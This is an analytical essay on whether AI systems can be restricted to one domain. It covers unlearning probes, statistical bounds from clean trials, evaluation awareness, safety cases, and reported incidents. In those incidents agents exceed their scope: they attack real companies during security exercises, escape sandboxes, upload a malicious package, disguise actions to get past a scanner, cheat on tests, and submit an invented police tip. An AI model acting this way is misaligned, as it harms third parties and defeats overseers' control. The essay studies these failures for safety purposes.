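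Tests of this kind have found a lot of knowledge that exams miss, mostly in models that had supposedly unlearned it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used a small decoder at each layer of a model to turn its internal state back into text. Across several unlearning methods, the models mostly still had the sensitive content but had stopped expressing it. A model can therefore fail every multiple-choice question while a decoder recovers the answers from inside it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that attacks meant to recover unlearned knowledge succeeded more often when more of it remained, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers detected erased knowledge in the weights themselves, and it came back when they trained the model further, even on unrelated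 data. They don't yet know whether this also happens in the larger models that people use.

A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds something. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) contains an example of each outcome. After two reasoning models had unlearned a deceptive behaviour, one probe could still tell two contrasting conditions apart with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, so the models still represented the difference. Another probe, meant to predict which questions would make the original models give in, scored at most 0.68 for one model and 0.58 for the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since it hardly worked on the original behaviour, the researchers could not use it to tell whether any precursor of that behaviour had survived.

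The company should therefore try its probe on an unrestricted model that certainly knows about the chemists. If the probe finds that knowledge there but not in the catalyst designer, the negative result is some evidence that the catalyst designer lacks it, although the restricted model might store the same information in a different form. The result also would not show what the model could learn later.

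### Asking about something else

An easier test is to give the model requests from outside its domain. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark, does this in several languages and scores models on whether they accept requests that belong to their job and refuse the rest. Every model in the study was far from reliable, although simple changes to the prompts produced many more correct refusals.

A model that refuses to answer questions may still know the answers, so the tester has to get it to attempt them and then compare its score with chance. Some of the questions should come with a relevant text, because O'Brien's filtered models could answer questions about an excluded subject when they had a summary to read. The catalyst designer doesn't understand English, so the company would have to pose its questions as data, perhaps by having the model predict the next entry in a log of the chemists' decisions.

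Simple questions also put little pressure on a model to break a rule. Testers can add pressure by setting a goal that the model can reach only by breaking the rule. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which does this with computer security tasks, AI agents crossed a stated boundary in an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the company runs 3,000 independent trials and the catalyst designer never leaves its domain. If the true probability of a violation in each trial is p, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 per cent:

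(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If n trials produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. The company's 3,000 clean trials therefore put the rate at no more than about 0.1 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a rate into a number of incidents by multiplying it by the number of requests the model will receive. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million tasks would produce about 1,000 violations. There may be none, but 3,000 clean trials can't rule out 1,000. The company would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one violation per million tasks.

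Even very large tests leave some room for failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), some models made no mistakes in a million attempts at variations on a school maths problem, but the reported upper bound on their failure rate was still 5.3 per million. The approximation gives a lower figure, 3 per million, because it is less strict. A model that failed at a rate of 5.3 per million would get through a million attempts without a mistake only about once in 200 tries.

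The trials also have to be independent. If the company runs each of 30 situations 100 times, it has 3,000 trials but may have learned about only 30 situations. If the model always does the same thing in the same situation, the upper bound on the share of situations that lead to a violation is about 10 per cent.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One alternative is to make failures more common, measure them, and calculate back. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use the way safety training has changed the probabilities a model gives to each token to push the model back towards failure. From the failures they collect, they estimate how steeply the failure rate is changing and extrapolate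 to the original model's rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs and a lightweight scan of unlabelled ones, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, which might otherwise take hundreds of thousands of runs. But the method relies on a change made by safety training, so the company couldn't apply it directly to a model that it had restricted only by filtering.

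All of these estimates can fail if deployment differs from the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a test may miss failures because people later use the model on different inputs or on far more of them. Running more trials helps with the larger number of inputs but not with different kinds of input. If the company tested the catalyst designer without access to email and a technician later connects the email archive, even three million clean trials would be little evidence of how the model will behave with that access.

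Developers can make the test more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying recent conversations between users and an earlier model, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model responds. This works best if people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Developers can also keep measuring after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits designed to provoke failures.

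A mathematical guarantee can avoid the problem of unfamiliar prompts altogether. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) defines a domain certificate, which caps the probability that a model gives any particular forbidden answer:

P(answer y | prompt x) < ε, for every forbidden y and every possible x

To get such a cap, developers limit how far the model's probabilities can diverge from those of a second generator that produces only in-domain text. The guarantee covers untested prompts, including those an attacker wrote. However, the cap applies to each answer separately. If ε is one in a billion but a million different wordings would do the same harm, their probabilities could add up to 0.1 per cent, the same bound the company got from its 3,000 trials. Somebody also has to define which answers are forbidden, and the certificate covers only the model's written output,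 not the internal reasoning behind it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

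Suppose, as a worst case, that a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials and always respects its restriction when it does. Only about 120 of the 3,000 trials then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, so the upper bound from sampling rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. If the model never suspects a test in deployment, the higher bound would allow about 25,000 violations in a million tasks.

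This case is probably too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers, and another in which such remarks made a model refuse more often. The absence of remarks isn't reassuring either, because models that learn about evaluations during training may behave more safely in them without ever mentioning a test, according to research cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

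Tests can even make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Stating the correct purpose shifted its score substantially, and stating an incorrect one shifted it in the opposite direction. The models that most often misjudged a test's purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real work.

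*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that found a large effect in the other direction. The task offered an obvious way to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative. The result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence contains a hint about the test's purpose as well as the fact that there is a test.

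Researchers can also check a model's internal state for signs that it recognises a test. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2, and in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts a judge found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a test score for the effect of test awareness.

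*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat a violation as important evidence against a model even if the model thought it was in a simulation, partly because it may have no good reason to believe that the people in its task aren't real.

An AI model that designs catalysts and knows nothing about people can't suspect that it is being tested. It might still respond differently to artificial data that doesn't resemble real laboratory data, but it wouldn't do so in order to pass the test. A general model instructed to stick to catalysts could suspect a test and change its behavior to pass.

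### Stating the limits in a safety case

The company still has to explain why these results make the system safe enough to use. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular purpose and setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a true-or-false statement, for example that a model can't do a certain harmful thing. Critics can dispute the evidence, or accept it and deny that it supports the claim.

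The company's safety case might include a claim for each limit it has set.

| Limit | Claim | Evidence | How a critic could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model predicts the chemists' decisions no better than chance, even after 200 steps of practice | Transfer sets, probes and off-topic questions | Use a stronger probe, longer practice or a dataset that the company didn't choose |
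| Access | The model receives only reaction data and can send only recipes to the robot | An inspection of every connection, and failed attempts to send anything else | Look for a connection that the inspection missed, or one that somebody added later |
| Goals | The model prefers a real catalyst to a false sensor reading | Simulated trials in which a contaminant raises the reading | Find a way of fooling the sensor that the trials didn't include |

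The claim about access is the easiest to check, because engineers designed the connections and can list them. It comes closest to the safety cases that Lee and colleagues describe in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers build a system to a precise specification and can reason from its parts to the whole. A trained model has no such specification for its knowledge, and its developers discover what it can do only after training. The claim about knowledge therefore depends on tests, which have statistical limits. The claim about goals is the hardest to support, because ordinary trials can't distinguish a model whose goal is to produce ammonia from one whose goal is to get high readings.

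Critics should also look for a single event that would defeat several claims. Connecting the email archive would break the limit on access immediately, and the limit on knowledge as soon as the model began to learn from the messages. A safety case that treated the two limits as independent layers of protection would overstate the system's safety.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies a similar structure to general models. The first of eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models, those with aims their developers didn't intend, is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The company admits that these capabilities might be stronger, and that its models might recognise tests more often, than it believes. The catalyst company would have to make similar admissions about its claim on knowledge, since a negative result from a probe or an exam is only as reliable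 as the test.

A safety case can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model from another company, which may change it without notice. They propose that a government body or an accredited third party check the evidence and whether the safeguards still work. If the catalyst designer used such a model, its owners would have to repeat their tests after every update, including unannounced ones.

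## Do today's general AI agents stay within the tasks they are given?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are general models. An agent, which is a model that can use tools and take many steps by itself, may prepare a company's accounts in the morning and repair its website in the afternoon. Its instructions and access change between tasks, but its knowledge and skills stay the same. Such an agent can be told to stay within its task, but it still has the skills to do other things.

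### Written rules

Developers give their models general rules about scope as well as instructions for each job. OpenAI publishes its general rules in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and may not adopt self-preservation or gathering resources as its own goal. On long jobs, it must stay within an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must stop and ask.

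Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to guard against convenient reasoning when it is denied permission or a test fails. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real or that a boundary doesn't apply, and it should report that it can't do a task rather than bypass a safeguard.

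Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027, so nobody knows how well models will follow it.

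Giving a model permission to fail helps only if training makes it treat failure as acceptable, but much of its training rewards it for solving hard problems.

### Gaps in the instructions

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. It had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one page had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)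 reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic didn't discover it until late September, a delay the police called unacceptable.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content when it sent the police an invented tip, and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The instructions listed forbidden actions, and sending a form wasn't among them. A list of permitted actions that included filling in forms but not sending them would have prevented this. The missing rule doesn't fully explain what happened, though, because most people would know not to send the police an invented tip even if nobody had forbidden it.

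Unclear boundaries also contributed to more serious incidents. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a target machine. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. They also stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

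In one of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised the company was real, assumed the exercise included it, and attacked. Anthropic later re-ran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. So a clearer boundary would probably have helped, but Anthropic also considers the model reckless for almost never questioning its assumption.

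### Persistence

Most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) have a different cause, which the company calls persistence. When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It did this on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee during a researcher's statistics project. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

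OpenAI had similar trouble with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which the model worked on a public benchmark for training small language models. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly. The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it worked to get around the sandbox.

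In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and told its user that this was to get past the scanner. The boundary was clear, and the model had recognized it. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks. Training them to remember better helped them behave as intended for longer.

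The incident that most worried Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. During a capture-the-flag exercise, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model later got into a real security company's database. Its task was only to retrieve a piece of data, but along the way it looked for money to pay for something it needed, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Everything it did still served the exercise, and Anthropic does not report that the model gathered resources for any later purpose.

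Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but further experiments changed its view. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Claude's constitution warns against this habit, but the warning did not prevent it.

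An unreleased research model behaved better in another of the four incidents, stopping its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, the model continued attacking in most of the runs.

Other organisations' tests have had similar results. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did in such tests at the time. Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites during a test in May, although Google says the model stopped each time.

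### Did the models have aims of their own?

Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI likewise describes its long-running model as taking unwanted actions to achieve the user's goal.

A more serious incident happened in July, but OpenAI's account is less specific about why the models acted as they did. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, but that doesn't show that they had a goal of their own, since Opus 4.7 also attacked a company without being asked to while it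 was trying to complete its exercise.

These findings depend partly on the models' written reasoning, which can leave things out. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal state, it found weak signs that the model was sometimes less confident than its statements suggested. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate the four incidents.

Models sometimes act on a motivation of their own. In a separate set of case studies, Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment when it goes against a user's instructions, and gives protecting another model and steering a human coworker as examples. In the company's earlier work, models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage in test scenarios. The right remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions and permission to fail might be enough for a model that is merely too persistent, but a model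 with its own aim would have a reason to look for gaps in even the clearest instructions.

### How often agents leave their scope

Measured rates of agents leaving their assigned scope vary enormously, mainly because some tests give a model far more reason and opportunity to do so than others. Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted how often models took a severely harmful action. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, where using outside credentials or files counted as a violation. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives a figure from automatic monitoring.

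| Situation | Model | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cybersecurity exercise | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) |
| Exercise with no solution inside the scope | Mythos 5 | About 80 per cent |
| | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | About 30 per cent |
| Deliberately weakened sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39 per cent of scenarios |
| | Opus 5.5 | 3.3 per cent of scenarios |
| | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1 per cent of scenarios |
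| Monitored use | Mythos Preview | Under 0.01 per cent of completions |

AISI's sample is small. If its runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate in that exercise would be about 11 to 35 per cent.

The last figure looks reassuring, but it counts completions, the separate pieces of output a model produces, and a long job can require hundreds of them. Suppose a job takes 500 completions, each with an independent 0.01 per cent chance of getting round a restriction. The chance of at least one violation is

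1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent of jobs. The true share would be lower if violations cluster in a few jobs, which seems likely, since a persistent model that meets one obstacle may try several ways past it.

In the weakened sandbox, the rate fell by a factor of about 12 from Mythos 5 to newer models. Some of this improvement may be because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. The comparison with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar weakness, because those models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what they would do on a real network. A rate of 3.1 per cent is also still high for anything that happens often.

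Neither company's earlier tests had predicted these failures. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked on shorter tasks, so they did not reveal what its long-running model would do over many hours.

### Falling back on limited access

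Both companies responded by restricting what their models can reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces stricter isolation from the internet and a two-week pause in some training. It also describes a monitoring system that alerts staff to likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers.

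OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) points out that isolation alone had already not been enough in the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment. The company also searched recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox and found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had used configuration errors.

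Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested such monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which is domain restriction applied to actions. An agent without access to the police form could not have sent the tip, whether or not its instructions mentioned forms.

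### Systems without the skills

The models in these incidents were general, and many were excellent at computer security. Their failures show that an instruction is a weak limit on a capable and persistent agent, especially when the task is impossible within the rules. Because all of these models had the ability to leave their tasks, the incidents don't show that restricting what a model knows would be an equally weak limit.

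Restricting the AI to one subject would probably not have prevented the break-ins during cybersecurity exercises, even if the restriction had worked perfectly. Attacking a real company takes the same skills as attacking a simulated one, so an AI that knew only about computer security could have made the same mistake. In the statistics project, by contrast, a model that knew statistics but nothing about how websites control access would have had much more difficulty getting the data without paying.

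OpenAI's earlier models provide a little evidence that a lack of skill can keep a model contained when an instruction doesn't, since they failed to find a way out of the sandbox and gave up. But they were also less persistent, so lack of skill may not have been the main reason they stayed inside. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting two otherwise similar models in the weakened sandbox, one trained without computer security material and one unrestricted. If both tried to get out equally often but only the unrestricted model succeeded, the missing knowledge would explain the difference.

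Some harmful actions need so little skill that removing the ability to do them would make an agent useless for most work. To send the false tip, Haiku 4.5 only had to write a few sentences and submit a form.

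## Would a domain-restricted AI be useful enough to be built?

General agents are appealing largely because they can do many different jobs. A restricted AI would have to compete with them, so it would need to do enough valuable work for users to accept its limits. Some critics also want it to reduce the danger from general systems that other people build, and they doubt that any safe system could do this.

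### What narrow systems could provide

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people could get most of the benefits of AI from systems that are expert in one domain. He calls a system domain-specific if it would have to be redesigned to work in another domain. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not learn to sort mail from repeated demonstrations, whereas an average person can become a cook or a driver with some practice. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he went further and said that narrow superintelligent systems would provide all the economic and knowledge benefits, so there is no reason to build a general one.

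AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, is a common example of a domain-restricted AI. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that it needed only a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. Aguirre, a physicist who wants governments to prevent the development of AGI, argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist because it already has physicists who could use better tools. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at such tools, although he admits that some cures would take longer to find and that this would be a real loss.

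The size of that cost depends on how much of the work the tools can do. If a tool takes over a fraction f of a project and does that part s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, two of which are spent working out protein structures. A tool that works out the structures instantly would shorten the project to eight years, a speed-up of 1.25, and improving the tool further would not help. A general system that did every part only twice as fast would finish in five years. Developers could add more narrow tools, for example to predict side effects or plan trials. But as the tools cover more of the project and people do less between them, the collection becomes more like a general system. Aguirre accepts such combinations if people can monitor and understand how the parts work together.

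Some jobs, such as driving, also need more knowledge than their descriptions suggest. Fairly small AI systems can drive with moderate reliability, but Aguirre notes that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to become reliable enough to be safe.

### Time to interrupt an accident

Mateusz uses "Bounded AI" to mean an AI that is useful within its domain and whose developers have good reason to believe that its effects will stay within acceptable limits. He imagines two thresholds of capability. Systems above the lower one can deliver a large share of the benefits people expect from superintelligence, and systems above the higher one could cause a catastrophe that nobody can stop. Developers would aim for the "Goldilocks zone" between them. He conjectures that systems in this zone can deliver those benefits safely.

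For each system, developers would specify how large its effects may become and how reliably people can interrupt them, both inside and outside its domain. The limits should be stricter outside the domain, where people usually have less control. A system with limited skills is also easier to interrupt, because it has fewer ways to get around the people trying to stop it. If developers are unsure how capable a system is, they need a more reliable way to interrupt it.

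This protection works only if people notice the harm before it becomes unacceptable. Chemists could stop a robot when a vessel starts to leak, but they could not undo years of damage from a catalyst that had seemed harmless. Mateusz therefore warns about high-risk domains such as medical research and psychotherapy, where the skills that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that do serious damage. He rules out automating alignment research as a whole because people don't understand it well enough to set the limits, but he would let an AI do parts of it that people can reliably check.

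The research group Dovetail is more optimistic about very powerful systems. Its *Domain-limited optimization* hypothesises that an optimiser can be arbitrarily strong and still safe if it changes the world only along certain dimensions. The energy in a power line could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand the physics well enough to know that it will stay in the wire, and Dovetail hopes that systems theory will provide a similar understanding of optimisation. However, electricity doesn't look for gaps in its insulation, so the analogy holds only for an optimiser that doesn't look for ways out of its domain. Dovetail also mentions that some systems may stay within a domain only temporarily, though often for an extremely long time.

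Bengio and colleagues suggest combining narrow knowledge with a limited range of actions, a short planning horizon and a second AI that checks proposed actions. Their own Scientist AI would have no goals and could do little beyond answering questions, with each limit serving as a backup in case the other fails.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus uses Aguirre's division of AGI into autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in its domain but has little autonomy or generality, while a robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have both autonomy and intelligence, but the Consensus considers its loss-of-control risk negligible because its skills would be so narrow. It also warns that methods for avoiding dangerous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

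### How narrow systems perform in science and medicine

Recent comparisons of language models in science mostly favour general ones. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about real experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent accuracy, while four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) found that general models from industry, with one exception, beat science models on tests of scientific knowledge, and that the gap was larger in logical reasoning. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that general models also gave the most correct answers in astronomy, and concluded that the value of specialisation depends on the task and on how people will use the model. In medicine, *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision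 Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence that specialised models consistently do better in everyday clinical practice.

However, *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, reports that small specialised models often outperform much larger general ones. One explanation it offers is that a general model uses much of its capacity for casual conversation and other things that a scientific task may not need. The amount of available data also matters. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared one model trained on data from all fields with four models each trained on a single field. The specialist did better in biology, which had the most data, and slightly better in social science. In medicine and chemistry, which had much less data, the specialists did not consistently beat the general model.

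These results reflect the models on the market more than the effects of domain restriction. Many specialised models are general models with extra training in one subject, so they still know a great deal about other subjects, including people. The comparisons also mix models of different sizes. The best of the four science models in *Science Edge Evaluation* was large, at 397 billion parameters, and beat several mid-tier general models. Differences in size and training may explain part of the gap.

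Microsoft's medical work shows how a company can sell a narrow product without restricting what the underlying model knows. Suleyman (2025), who leads the company's AI division, announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that the division would work on systems that "tend towards the domain specific". He argued that such systems would be easier to align and contain than an unlimited superintelligence, and gave medical diagnosis as his main example.

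In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. In simulations of difficult published cases, it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians working alone with reference materials, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). The report adds that the study didn't include the specialists or teams of doctors who would normally handle such cases.

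MAI-DxO organises several AI agents into a panel that questions the patient, orders tests and discusses the diagnosis. The agents run on general models. Microsoft tried models from several companies and got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Сизов, the study's data suggest that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models and that the panel adds a further gain. Hospitals could limit what such a system does, but it would still contain a general model's knowledge of people. Another of Suleyman's planned products, a personal companion for everyone who wants one, would have to know its user well, which would make it very different from Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie.

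### A safe system among unsafe ones

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a weak AI may be safe but wouldn't stop others from building a dangerous one. This would apply even if narrow systems were the best at every job. His list of dangers on MIRI's website describes this as a "safe-but-useless" trade-off. He argues that ever weaker organisations become able to build AGI because powerful chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. He writes that a sponge is also safe, but building one would not prevent a careless laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

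He concludes that the first developers of AGI must use it for a "pivotal" task, one large enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it because it would take slightly more power than a pivotal task needs.

Yudkowsky argues that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough for such a task. The developers would have to overcome opponents about as capable as themselves. If people could do this without AI, they wouldn't need to wait for it. The AI must therefore be able to work out things its developers can't, and weakness alone can't make a system that capable safe. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown.

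This objection applies to weak systems and doesn't rule out domain restriction for strong ones. Yudkowsky's own plans for a limited AI include domaining because he wants a system that could do something decisive while thinking about only the dangerous subjects its task requires. Supporters of narrow tools, by contrast, hope restriction will make such a powerful system unnecessary.

Hubinger thought that a STEM AI, though narrow, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI by solving problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology, which involve only science and engineering. Its owners might then get far enough ahead of everyone else to invest heavily in aligning other systems. But because STEM AI can't do alignment research itself and might speed up other people's AI, it would make the world safer only if its owners used their lead for that work before others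 caught up.

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by giving an AI broad knowledge but no goals. Their Scientist AI could model people and help with safety research, including research on how to build more capable systems safely. But it would lose the protection that comes from an AI not knowing about people.

### One decisive system or rules for everyone

Yudkowsky and supporters of narrow AI disagree mainly about who will stop other developers from building dangerous general systems. Yudkowsky assumes governments and companies won't, so a single powerful system must. Supporters think rules and coordination can do it, in which case narrow systems only have to be useful.

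Halving the risk from every developer can reduce the overall risk more than making one developer perfectly safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose six developers are each working on a general AI, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. If one developer switches to a perfectly safe narrow system, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If a rule instead halves the risk from all six, it rises to 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent.

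A commenter on Mateusz's essay thought the plan expected too much of people. A world reasonable enough to stop at bounded systems, the commenter wrote, would not be rushing ahead with so little understanding of AI. The commenter added that persuading the leading companies would not be enough, because many others would soon be able to build dangerous systems. Mateusz replied that people's views of the risks and benefits depend partly on what kinds of AI are available. He hopes a good alternative could end the race to AGI by making it less attractive, but he didn't claim this would be easy.

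Getting every company to hold back at once is much harder than getting one to do so. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that "not doing things is very easy", which may be true for a single company. Suleyman concedes that developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster and operate more freely, and calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together.

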